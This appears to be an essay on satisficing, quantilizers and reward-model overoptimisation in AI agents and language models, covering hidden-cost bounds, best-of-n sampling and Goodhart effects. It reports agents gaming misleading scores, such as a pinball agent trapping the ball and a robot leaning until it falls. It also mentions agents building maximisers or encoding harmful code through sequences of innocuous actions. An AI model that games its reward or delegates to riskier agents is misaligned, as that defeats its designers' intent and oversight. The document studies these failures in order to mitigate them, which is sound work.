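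Tucker also defends strict satisficers against Bradley. He argues that 9 million units of well-being are a strong reason to choose an option, and therefore a reason to reject an alternative with 9 million and one. The agent does then have a reason not to do what is best. But the same reply would permit the assistant to cancel the program, since a report with 100 rounds also has a lot in its favor, so it will not persuade people who think canceling is wrong.

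### Dilemmas and postponement

Sorensen considers every choice from an endless series irrational, and writes of EverBetter Wine that "reason declares there is no permissible alternative" (quoted in Kraay). The philosopher Bruce Langtry thinks instead that a correct theory should recommend selecting some good option from such a series, and therefore shouldn't also recommend against selecting each one. Lewis's rule makes both recommendations. Langtry's requirement seems right for a theory meant to guide action, since nobody can follow advice to choose a number while avoiding all of them.

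A satisficer can still face a dilemma if the threshold is too high. Under the bounded scoring, a threshold of 1 forbids every number of rounds, just as Sorensen's view does. A developer who didn't know that the learned scores level off could accidentally set such a threshold, and an assistant that kept revising until it met the threshold would never hand over the report.

Even a threshold that the assistant can meet may not make it stop. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite time* considers an agent that can produce some value now or wait and produce more. Unlike optimising, an absolute threshold permits the agent to stop waiting at some point, but it also permits the agent to wait at every point, because producing more later would be satisfactory too. The encyclopedia suggests that the only solution is probably to judge rules instead of single acts.

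Simon's version of satisficing is already a rule of this kind, since a satisficer takes the first option that meets the threshold. An assistant with a threshold of 0.99 would stop after exactly 100 rounds. The drawback is that it always hands over the worst report the threshold allows.

### A creator with no best world

Philosophers of religion have discussed the same problem on a larger scale. If there is no best possible world, then God, like the assistant, can't choose the best option. William Rowe argued that a perfect creator would then be impossible. Kraay sets out this type of argument as four claims that can't all be true:

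- For every possible world, there is a better one.
- If what an agent creates could have been better, the act of creating it could have been better.
- If the act could have been better, the agent could have been better.
- There could be a being whose power, knowledge, goodness and rationality are necessarily unsurpassable.

Whatever world such a being created, a better one would have been possible. The being could therefore have acted better and been better, which contradicts the claim that nothing could surpass it. Anyone who accepts the first three claims has to reject the last.

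Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder replied in 1994 that a better product does not require a better act. They describe a creator who first identifies the objective threshold that separates worlds worth creating from the rest, and then selects one of the acceptable worlds at random. A better world was always possible, but on their view the creator could not have acted better.

Kraay objects that defenders of divine satisficing assume what they need to prove, namely that an unsurpassable being could settle for a world that is merely good enough. He uses Slote's example of a fountain of youth, whose rays give more life and happiness to people who stand closer to it. There is always a closer position, and Slote thinks it rational to stop at some distance. But Slote also distinguishes what is rational from what is ideally rational, so one agent can act permissibly while another does better, which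 is a problem if the first agent is supposed to be unsurpassable.

Having no best option isn't a problem for the assistant. A permissible choice is enough, because the assistant only needs to act acceptably, not to be unsurpassable. Tucker also thinks several of the theistic replies are stronger than Kraay allows, because they require only a creator who wants as much good as possible and has a reason to accept less.

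The Howard-Snyders' model depends on the threshold being objective. If the creator could choose the threshold, a higher one would always exclude more of the worse worlds, so choosing a threshold would be as hard as choosing a world.

### Why the random device can't treat every option equally

An agent can avoid favouring any acceptable option by selecting at random if there are only finitely many. A fair die, for example, gives each of six options the same chance. This doesn't work when the options are all the numbers of rounds from 100 upwards, because there are infinitely many of them.

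Suppose each of these numbers had the same probability p. If p were 0.001, the first 1,001 numbers would have a total probability of 1.001, which is impossible. Any other p above zero fails in the same way once we add up more than 1/p numbers. If p were 0, the probabilities would add up to 0, but they must add up to 1 because the device is certain to select something. So there is no uniform lottery over an endless list of options.

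This proof uses countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an endless list of separate outcomes is the sum of their individual probabilities. Some theorists give up the rule, which lets them assign every number a probability of 0. But every finite range of numbers would then also have a probability of 0, so the result would exceed any given number with probability 1. No program that turns coin tosses into a number of rounds could carry out such a lottery, because the program's results obey countable additivity.

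A developer could draw evenly from 100 to 1,000 rounds, but would have to choose the upper limit. The alternative is a lottery that favours some numbers over others. For example, the assistant could toss a fair coin after the hundredth round and every later round, and continue only if it lands heads. It would stop after exactly 100 rounds half the time, and after 101 rounds on average. If it continued with a probability of 99%, the average would be 199. Both lotteries meet the threshold and fit the ordering equally well.

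Under the bounded scoring, the assistant could hold a lottery by drawing a score evenly from the range between 0.99 and 1, then revising until the report reached it. This would take no more than 200 rounds half the time, but the average number of rounds would be infinite, because the probability of needing n rounds, 100/(n(n − 1)) for every n above 100, shrinks so slowly. An even draw over scores also favors smaller numbers of rounds, making 101 rounds almost four times as likely as 200. The method can't be used under the unbounded scoring, where the acceptable scores run from the threshold to infinity, because no even draw over that range exists.

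The Howard-Snyders' creator therefore needs a distribution as well as a threshold, at least if the acceptable worlds form an endless list, as the numbers of rounds do, and the ranking of worlds determines neither. A developer also needs both, but can consult evidence such as records of how many times human editors revise a report before handing it over.

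## Quantilizers: drawing at random from the top of a trusted distribution

Suppose a developer has records of how many times human editors revise a report before handing it over. Half stop after one round, a quarter after two, an eighth after three, and so on, so the probability of n rounds is 1/2ⁿ. The assistant can use these records to imitate only the eighth of editors who revise most, so the developer doesn't have to invent a threshold and a lottery separately.

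Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer is an agent that draws at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by score. The base distribution represents behaviour the developer trusts, such as what people ordinarily do. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes the quantilizer as a formal version of satisficing.

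### How the draw works

For each option, the developer adds up the base probabilities of all the strictly better options. If the total is q or more, the quantilizer never chooses that option. The remaining options form the top fraction. If the lowest-ranked of them would take their total probability above q, the developer counts only enough of its probability to reach q. Dividing the counted probabilities by q then makes them add up to 1.

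With q = 1/8, the assistant chooses only among options of four rounds or more, because these make up the best 1/8 of the base distribution (1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/8). Dividing each of their base probabilities by 1/8 gives four rounds a probability of 1/2, five rounds 1/4, six rounds 1/8, and so on. The assistant averages five rounds, compared with two for the editors.

If q were 0.1, the options with five or more rounds would supply 0.0625 of base probability, and four rounds would supply the other 0.0375. The assistant would then stop after four rounds 37.5% of the time.

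This calculation measures the base probability of the options better than each option, so it doesn't need a best option. It also uses only the ordering, so the scorings r(n) = n and r(n) = 1 − 1/n give the same draw. But the ordering has to be complete and transitive. In a cycle of three equally likely reports, each report has a better one with a base probability of 1/3, so a quantilizer with q = 1/4 could not choose any of them.

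The developer doesn't need to know the base probabilities exactly, because the assistant can draw 8,000 options from the base distribution, rank them, and pick one at random from the top 1,000. This method takes many draws when q is small. Finding a single option in the top millionth, for example, takes about a million.

With q = 1, a quantilizer imitates the base distribution. If there are finitely many options, it approaches a maximiser as q shrinks towards 0. In the revision example, it doesn't settle on any option, because the minimum number of rounds keeps rising as q shrinks.

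### Why hidden costs grow by at most 1/q

Taylor proposes drawing at random because a score may leave out something important. For example, an agent that maximises its stock market winnings might cause a crash that its score doesn't measure.

Let c(a) be the unmeasured cost of option a, which can be any number from zero upwards. Let γ(a) be the option's base probability and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The quantilizer never multiplies a base probability by more than 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the options gives:

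Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. With q = 0.1 it is at most 10 times as high, and with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. The developer doesn't have to know what the harm is or which options cause it.

Suppose 1% of the editors' reports contain a mistake that the reward model can't detect. With q = 1/8, at most 8% of the assistant's reports will contain one. The figure reaches 8% if all the editors' mistakes are in reports with four or more rounds. An assistant that always revised a million times would have no such limit. The editors almost never revise that much, so their 1% rate would barely change even if every report with a million rounds contained a mistake.

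### Why no other lottery does better under the same limit

Other lotteries, such as copying the editors exactly, also keep hidden harm within eight times the editors'. But Taylor showed that the quantilizer has the highest expected score of any lottery with this guarantee.

To see why, suppose a lottery meets the limit for every possible cost. It then can't give any number of rounds more than eight times the probability the editors give it. If it gave ten rounds nine times their probability, a cost that arose only at ten rounds would be nine times as high. Five rounds can therefore have a probability of at most 8/32 = 1/4, six rounds at most 1/8, and so on. The best lottery gives every high number its maximum probability and leaves out the low ones, which is what the quantilizer does.

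The argument works even if there is no highest number of rounds. Under the limit, the probability of doing at least k rounds can be at most eight times the editors' probability of doing so, and no more than 1. The quantilizer reaches this ceiling for every k, so no other lottery within the limit is more likely to reach any given number of rounds, under either scoring. The limit on hidden costs therefore creates a best option where there was none, although that option is a lottery and not a number of rounds.

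Penalizing drift from the starting model doesn't always have this effect. A penalty of strength τ multiplies each base probability by e^(r/τ). Under the unbounded scoring with τ = 1, each further round multiplies the weighted probability by e/2, or about 1.36. The weighted probabilities then have no finite sum, so they can't be rescaled to add up to 1, and no optimal policy exists. With τ = 2 the factor is about 0.82, and the assistant does 5.7 rounds on average. Whether an optimal policy exists depends on the size of the scores, which a quantilizer doesn't use.

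### Choosing q

The table shows what happens in the revision example as q gets smaller.

| q | Fewest rounds | Average rounds | Average score, r(n) = 1 − 1/n | Limit on hidden costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.31 | same as the editors' |
| 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 0.61 | 2 times the editors' |
| 1/8 | 4 | 5 | 0.79 | 8 times |
| 1/1,024 | 11 | 12 | 0.92 | 1,024 times |

Each halving of q adds a round to the average, so a smaller q always scores higher. Choosing q therefore has the same problem as choosing an option directly, because no value of q is best.

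A limit on the share of reports with undetected mistakes would determine q. If 1% of the editors' reports contain such mistakes and the client can accept 8%, then q must be at least 1/8, which is also the best of the allowed values. The ordering doesn't supply this limit, but a client can set it without knowing anything about rounds of revision, which makes it easier to justify than a cap of 50 rounds.

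Another way to choose q is to weigh the hidden loss against the score. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a guarantee that applies when no option's score is below its true value. If the base distribution's expected hidden loss is at most k, in the same units as the score, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. If k is 0.01, q = 1/8 gives the highest guarantee under the bounded scoring, 0.79 − 0.08 = 0.71. Under the unbounded scoring, the best q is 1/128, which gives an average of nine rounds and a guarantee of 9 − 1.28 = 7.72. Both scorings now have a best q, but finding it requires the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

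Both methods also require estimating a cost that the score doesn't measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, raises this problem and compares the setting to a knob. Turning the knob seems to improve performance, but the risk also rises until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this could happen. A text generator produces responses 1 and 2 with a probability of 0.49 each and response 3 with a probability of 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. A maximiser therefore always picks response 3, the worst of them. A quantilizer with the generator as its base distribution would give these results:

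| q | Chance of response 3 | Average learned score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.51 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The learned score keeps rising as q falls in the table, so a developer who looked only at that score would keep lowering q. But acceptability peaks at q = 0.51 and falls below the generator's own level once q drops under about 0.064.

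*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a general result of this kind "Goldilocks' Law". Unless people specify what they want in astronomical detail, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises its expected score brings about a catastrophe. An agent constrained to stay close enough to an uninformed starting distribution can still improve on present performance, but the developer has to find out how close that is.

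When the developer can measure harm, data can help set q. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with a safe policy, a new policy trained for high reward, and a user's stated tolerance for harm. They cap how much more often the new policy may choose an action than the safe one does, and this cap plays the role of 1/q. They raise the cap step by step, estimating the harm each time from the safe policy's data, and stop before the estimate exceeds the tolerance. The estimate includes the next, unseen case, which they assume is the worst possible and weight more heavily as the cap rises.

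In the revision example, 1,000 faultless reports from editors and a tolerance of 8% would give a cap of roughly 87. More records would justify a higher cap, so the amount of evidence would determine q. When Prinster and colleagues tested the method on the design of artificial sequences resembling biological molecules, over 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals became infeasible. Policies with a moderate limit on infeasible proposals performed slightly better than the uncontrolled one, probably because they wasted fewer attempts. But this method controls only recorded harms, while Taylor's limit also covers harms nobody has noticed.

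### What the assistant ought to do

Taylor proposed quantilizers as a design for agents, not as a theory of obligation, but we can derive duties from them. We can call an option permitted if the quantilizer might draw it, and something obligatory if it is true of every option it might draw. This is the best-worlds rule with the top fraction of options in place of the best ones.

With q = 1/8, the assistant ought to revise at least four times and may stop at any point from then on. Lewis's rule generates an endless series of duties here, but the quantilizer rule requires no more than four revisions, so any number from four upwards fulfils every duty. The top fraction is never empty, so whatever is obligatory is also permitted, as the axiom D* requires.

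These duties don't require the assistant to draw at random. An assistant that always revised a million times would fulfil all of them but lose the limit on hidden costs. Even always stopping after four rounds would break the limit, because the assistant would then choose four rounds 16 times as often as the editors do. The assistant's main duty must therefore be to draw at random from the top eighth of the editors' distribution and then do what it has drawn. Nobody can check this from a single report, but an auditor of 800 reports would expect about 400 with exactly four rounds and about 200 with five.

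Suppose the assistant draws four. It knows that five rounds rank higher, and it could easily do one more. But if it added a round whenever it drew four, it would stop after five rounds three quarters of the time, which is 24 times as often as the editors. If it added a round to every draw, it would become a quantilizer with q = 1/16, and the limit on hidden costs would double. The same reasoning would then favour adding another round, and another. Stopping at four is acceptable because the assistant had good reason to use the lottery that produced it, and the lottery protects against hidden costs only if the assistant also accepts the low draws. Like Eve with her pieces of apple, the assistant must be able to commit itself, and a developer can arrange this by programming it not to reconsider.

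This defence works only if the score might be wrong. If the reward model captured everything that mattered, there would be no hidden costs, every budget would allow every q, and there would be no reason to prefer the top eighth to the top sixteenth. The assistant would still stop, but at an arbitrary place, and Bradley's objection that it gives up something better for no reason would apply again. A quantilizer is thus a good way to decide how far to trust a ranking, but it doesn't explain where to stop when the ranking is correct and has no best option.

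Whether randomising helps also depends on the kind of error. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents that sometimes observe a false reward. One of them finds all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, picks one at random, and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states have false rewards and high-reward states are plentiful, this agent loses at most about 0.06 per step on a scale from 0 to 1, while agents that seek the highest reward can lose almost everything. Randomising helps because false rewards tend to be in the states a maximiser would choose, and it would gain nothing if they were scattered at random.

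### Changing the options or the editors

The set of permitted options can change for reasons that seem irrelevant. Suppose half of the editors start handing over unrevised drafts, which rank below every revised report, while the other half carry on as before. The probability of each number of rounds halves, so the top eighth now begins at three rounds. The assistant may now stop after three rounds, which it could not do before, even though the only new option is handing over an unrevised draft, which it may never choose.

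Adding an option at the top of the ranking can have a much larger effect. Suppose editors pass an eighth of all reports to a specialist, whose version ranks above any amount of revision. That option fills the whole top eighth, so the assistant ought to use the specialist and may not choose even a million rounds of revision.

Removing options can relax a duty too. If the assistant has time for at most five rounds and the developer rescales the editors' probabilities to fit that limit, the assistant stops after three rounds 23% of the time, whereas the best-worlds rule would require five. With a limit of 50 rounds, the chance of stopping after three is about 6 in a quadrillion. Strictly, even that chance makes three rounds permissible, so the assistant has no duty to do at least four. A developer could ignore such small probabilities, but would then have to choose a cutoff.

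The base distribution matters most of all. With q = 1/8 and the same ordering throughout, different records produce very different duties:

| Base distribution | Fewest rounds the assistant may do |
|---|---|
| After each round, half of the remaining editors stop | 4 |
| After each round, a tenth of the remaining editors stop | 20 |
| Every number from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely | 876 |
| All editors revise exactly twice | 2, which is also the most |

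A defender can reply that the base distribution is evidence about which behaviour is safe, so different evidence ought to lead to different duties. Adding an option that no editor ever chooses changes nothing. The reply is reasonable if the records come from editors who really work differently. It is less convincing when half of them stop revising, since that doesn't show that three rounds are better or that four are riskier.

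### When imitation or maximising has the better guarantee

The limit on hidden costs assumes that the score may overrate an option but never underrate it. Carey examines other assumptions by dividing true performance into the score and a hidden reward, which can be positive or negative. For each assumption, the table shows which strategy has the best guaranteed performance.

| Hidden reward | Best guarantee |
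|---|---|
| has a ceiling but no floor | quantilizing |
| has a floor but no ceiling | maximising the score, or imitation |
| has neither | imitation |

If hidden rewards can be positive but only up to some limit, the quantilizer's guarantee still holds but is weaker. Suppose the editors' average hidden loss is 0.01 and q is 1/8. If no option has a positive hidden reward, the quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most 0.08. If hidden rewards can be as high as 1, the expected loss can be as high as 7.08, because benefits from the editors' usual choices may offset large losses from their rare ones in the average.

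A floor makes maximising safer by limiting the hidden loss. If no option has a hidden loss above 0.1, 1,000 rounds guarantee performance of 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899 under the bounded scoring. If the hidden loss could reach 1, the same choice would guarantee nothing, while imitating the editors would guarantee about 0.30. In the revision example, maximising also faces the original difficulty that no option is best, because each extra round guarantees slightly more.

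Without limits on hidden benefits and losses, only imitating the editors guarantees anything. Suppose each report with fewer than four rounds has a hidden benefit of 10, and every other report has a hidden loss of 70. The benefits and losses cancel out across the editors, since 7/8 × 10 equals 1/8 × 70, but a quantilizer with q = 1/8 loses 70 every time. Multiplying both figures by a thousand would leave the editors' average unchanged but raise the quantilizer's loss to 70,000. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

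Imitation can be best even when the score errs only by overrating options. Under the bounded scoring, moving from imitation to q = 1/2 raises the average score by 0.31 but may double the hidden loss, so the guarantee improves only if the editors' expected loss is below 0.31.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the base distribution and a deliberately misleading score:

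- A car had to reach a finish line on a hill, but it scored for being far to the right. A maximiser stayed on the hill without finishing.
- A one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but it scored for leaning forwards. A maximiser leaned until it fell over.
- A pinball player earned the normal game score, but its designer didn't want it to trap the ball between two bumpers. A maximiser did exactly that.

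The quantilizers outperformed the maximisers on all three tasks when judged by what the designer wanted. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Pinball is the only task with a theoretical guarantee, because its hidden reward can't exceed zero. The agents had only a sample of demonstrations and learned to copy them imperfectly, so they didn't follow the exact rule that the theorems describe. The results support quantilizing over maximising a bad score, but give little reason to prefer it to imitating people.

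### Is a quantilizer just a restricted maximiser?

One criticism is that a quantilizer is no different from a maximiser that can send only a short message. A three-bit message can take 2³ = 8 forms, which corresponds to q = 1/8. In general, a given q corresponds to a message of log₂(1/q) bits.

Apart from a few bits, a quantilizer and a maximiser restricted to a short message score equally well. Suppose the maximiser has a fixed list of random draws from the base distribution and uses its message to name one of them. On average, one draw in eight falls in the top eighth, so with three bits or slightly more it can usually name a draw that a quantilizer choosing from that eighth might have chosen. Conversely, suppose the base distribution assigns a probability of about 1/2^m to each strategy that takes m bits to describe. A quantilizer with q slightly below that probability then chooses something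 at least as good as the best of those strategies. Restricting what an AI system can output is an old safety proposal, and critics who consider it inadequate conclude that quantilizers are inadequate too.

The equivalence concerns scores, but the danger depends on the base distribution. If the base distribution is random computer programs, a harmful 20-bit program has about a one-in-a-million probability, and a quantilizer with q that small could choose it every time. If it is human behaviour, a catastrophic plan may be just as short to describe but far less common. A three-bit message then only selects one of eight things a person might have done. Taking the best of eight fresh draws also makes no option more than eight times as likely as before, so this restricted maximiser has the same limit on hidden costs.

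The criticism does show that a large q limits what a quantilizer can achieve. If people succeed at a task only once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to succeed reliably, and it may then do a million times as much hidden harm as people would.

### Finding a base distribution to trust

*Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted distribution could come from. Random motor commands are a poor base distribution for a robot that makes coffee, because almost all of them would only make it twitch. The actions of human operators steering the robot by remote control are a better one. If the operators succeed half the time, a robot that draws from the top quarter of their attempts should do better than they do.

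Learning a distribution from people raises another problem. A very accurate model might predict a person's next action almost with certainty, which would leave the quantilizer as little choice as it has with the editors who always revise twice. A less accurate model would spread the probability more widely, but partly because of its own errors, and there is no reason to think those errors are safe.

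How the options are described can also matter. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a state with a falsely high reward. Common ways of randomising over actions almost always lead to the second state, while an agent that chooses between the two states with equal probability ends up there only half the time.

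A good base distribution can make an agent less likely to hand its task to a more dangerous one. MIRI notes that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since doing so can be an effective way to get a good enough result. If one editor in a million would build a maximiser, a quantilizer with q = 1/8 would do so at most eight times in a million. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method of choosing when it improves itself or builds new agents. The objection is strongest for a system that writes AI software, because building new agents is an ordinary action for it, so the base distribution does little to prevent it.

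### Many draws in a row

An assistant usually writes more than one report. Over ten independent draws with q = 1/8, it may produce some sequences of choices 8¹⁰ (about a billion) times as often as the editors would. Suppose that ten reports in a row with at least four rounds each would overload a shared computer and delay an urgent job. The assistant would cause this delay every time it wrote ten reports, compared with about once in a billion times for ten editors.

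This factor matters only for costs that depend on how the choices combine. If each report has its own hidden cost and the costs simply add up, the expected total is at most eight times the editors' expected total. Adding the costs seems fair for unrelated reports, but the assumption can fail badly elsewhere. For example, a program might buy or sell one share every minute. Each decision is ordinary, but if another computer records the decisions as ones and zeros, a long sequence could spell out harmful code.

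The assistant can avoid compounding by drawing one plan for all ten reports. The table compares the methods under the unbounded scoring, with plans ranked by total number of rounds.

| Method for ten reports | Average total rounds | Limit on hidden costs |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the editors | 20 | same as the editors' |
| Ten draws with q = 0.81 | 22.3 | 8 times the editors' |
| One plan from the top eighth | 28.2 | 8 times |
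| Ten draws with q = 1/8 | 50 | about a billion times |

Drawing a whole plan at once achieves more than ten cautious draws with the same limit, but much less than ten separate draws from the top eighth. Drawing whole plans also requires the developer to compare them, and a ranking of single reports isn't enough for that. For example, it doesn't determine whether one report with ten rounds and another with two are better than two reports with five rounds each.

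The limit is often very loose in practice. In *SPoRt*, Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal quickly without touching a hazard. They capped the ratio of the new policy's probability for an action to a safe policy's at a number α, so over T steps the chance of failure can grow by a factor of at most α^T. The safe policy's estimated chance of failure was at most 0.009. With 21 steps, the theoretical limit reached 1, where it rules nothing out, at an α of only about 1.25. But 1,000 test runs for each setting implied a failure rate of no more than about 0.025 for values of α up to that point.

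For a policy trained with the cap in place, that estimate stayed at about 0.025 even when α was 100, and the robot reached the goal about 14% faster. A policy trained without regard for the hazard became much more dangerous at that setting, and its average path went straight through the hazard. The worst case was therefore far from typical, but the size of the gap depended on the policy, and the cap alone could not guarantee a large one.

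The computer scientist Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizers to Markov decision processes in a way that avoids this compounding. For each state, Kosoy's method divides the share of time the agent spends there by the share a trusted policy spends there, giving less weight to later steps. It then maximises the expected reward minus a penalty proportional to the largest of these ratios. A policy that spends eight times as long as the trusted one in some state has a ratio of 8 there, however many steps it takes. The method assumes that each state has its own hidden harm and that these harms add up over time. To account for the overloaded computer, the state would therefore have to include a count of recent long revisions.

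With finitely many states, the extreme value theorem guarantees that a best policy exists. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that a computer can find one exactly in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The theorem doesn't cover unlimited revision, which has infinitely many states. But for a single report, the same trade-off still has a solution. Under the unbounded scoring, a penalty of 0.01 times the largest ratio again gives q = 1/128.

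## Measurements on language models: selecting harder on a learned score

Developers of language models often use best-of-n sampling, which is closely related to the quantilizer. The model generates n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. A larger n selects harder on the learned score, so researchers can vary n and measure how true quality changes.

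### Best-of-n and the top fraction

In the revision example, a best-of-8 assistant looks at eight of the editors' reports and hands over the most revised one. Half of the remaining editors stop after each round, so the chance that one editor revises at most k times is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, and the chance that all eight do is (1 − 1/2ᵏ)⁸. The chance that the chosen report went through exactly four rounds is (15/16)⁸ − (7/8)⁸, or about 0.25. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula for language models, assuming that no two answers have the same score.

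| | Best of 8 draws | Quantilizer with q = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rounds | 4.4 | 5 |
| Chance of fewer than four rounds | 34% | 0 |
| Largest increase in any option's probability | just under 8 times | 8 times |
| Chance of outranking an editor's report (ties count half) | 88% | 94% |
| Divergence from the editors | 1.16 | 2.08 |

The last row gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each option's new probability to its old one. Here the quantilizer makes each option it might choose eight times as likely, so its divergence is log 8, or 2.08.

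Researchers long calculated the divergence for best-of-n with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.20 for n = 8. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice, as with most long responses. In the revision example it is slightly too high because several editors often do the same number of rounds. With only two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, because the better answer's probability can at most double. The formula, however, gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

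Results for best-of-n are also informative about training with a penalty for drift. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest expected score that any policy can reach at each level of KL divergence. In its experiments, best-of-n stayed close to that limit.

### The first curves

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3-series language models against the proxies, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. As they optimised harder, the proxy score kept rising, but the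 gold score rose and then fell.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the change in the gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak would be at d = 2.5, or the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

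Larger proxies and more data raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that the result might differ with other training settings.

Random error alone would not explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise were normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy score would be a gain in the gold score. The gold score would therefore keep rising. The errors in these experiments must have had some other pattern, such as being worst among the answers with the highest scores.

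### When the errors have a heavy tail

A penalty for drift can fail completely if very large errors are not rare enough. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Under the unbounded scoring r(n) = n, the editors' scores have a light tail, because the chance of exceeding n halves with each further round. The scoring r(n) = 1.5ⁿ produces the same preference ordering but gives the editors' scores a heavy tail.

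The editors average 3 points under this scoring. Suppose the assistant imitates them exactly, except that it revises one report in a million 50 times. Its expected score rises from 3 to about 640, while its KL divergence from the editors is only 0.00002. If it revises even fewer reports, but each one more times, the expected score can rise without limit while the divergence approaches 0. Under r(n) = n, the same change to one report in a million would add only about 0.00005 points.

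Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can happen with any heavy-tailed score. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the enormous scores are errors, the assistant's work is no better than before, because almost every report is unchanged. They also prove that weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit if errors and true quality are independent, both have light tails, and true quality has no upper limit. But they acknowledge that errors are probably not independent of quality in practice.

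They extend the result to an agent that picks at random from the base model's answers that score above a threshold. They describe this agent as a possible model of a satisficer, and it is also a quantilizer whose q falls as the threshold rises. If errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the accepted answers returns to the base model's level as the threshold rises. A strict enough threshold therefore selects almost entirely for error, though a moderate one might have improved quality.

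A fixed q prevents unlimited scores because no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Under r(n) = 1.5ⁿ, a quantilizer with q = 1/8 averages about 10 points. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a limit on the Rényi divergence, which is more sensitive to large increases in the probability of rare answers. It proves that this limit also prevents unlimited scores for many heavy-tailed distributions, but its theorem doesn't cover tails as heavy as the one in this example.

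Kwa and colleagues then tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests a light tail, but its scores for random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text that the larger model would score highly. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but gain only about 0.02 points. The catastrophic case therefore doesn't seem to apply to these two models, but this is limited evidence about other models or other sources of reward.

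### How hard should a model select?

Overoptimisation still occurs with much newer models than those Gao and colleagues used. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) tested best-of-n with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Skywork reward model of similar size on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. As n grew towards 48, the learned score kept rising after accuracy began to fall.

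*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains the decline with a bound on how much true reward best-of-n can lose. One part of the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, because more draws make it more likely that a good answer is among them. The other part grows in proportion to ε√n, where ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the second part is about 0.1 at n = 100, ignoring constants. At n = 10,000 it is about 1, so the bound guarantees nothing because it allows a loss as large as the whole scale.

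Their alternative multiplies each answer's probability by an amount proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and excludes answers below the cutoff. This gives the highest scores less influence than best-of-n does. For a fixed degree of caution, the guarantee doesn't get worse with more draws. The table shows how the two methods changed the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, with up to 8,192 draws per question. GSM8K contains primary-school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

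| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, cautious | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

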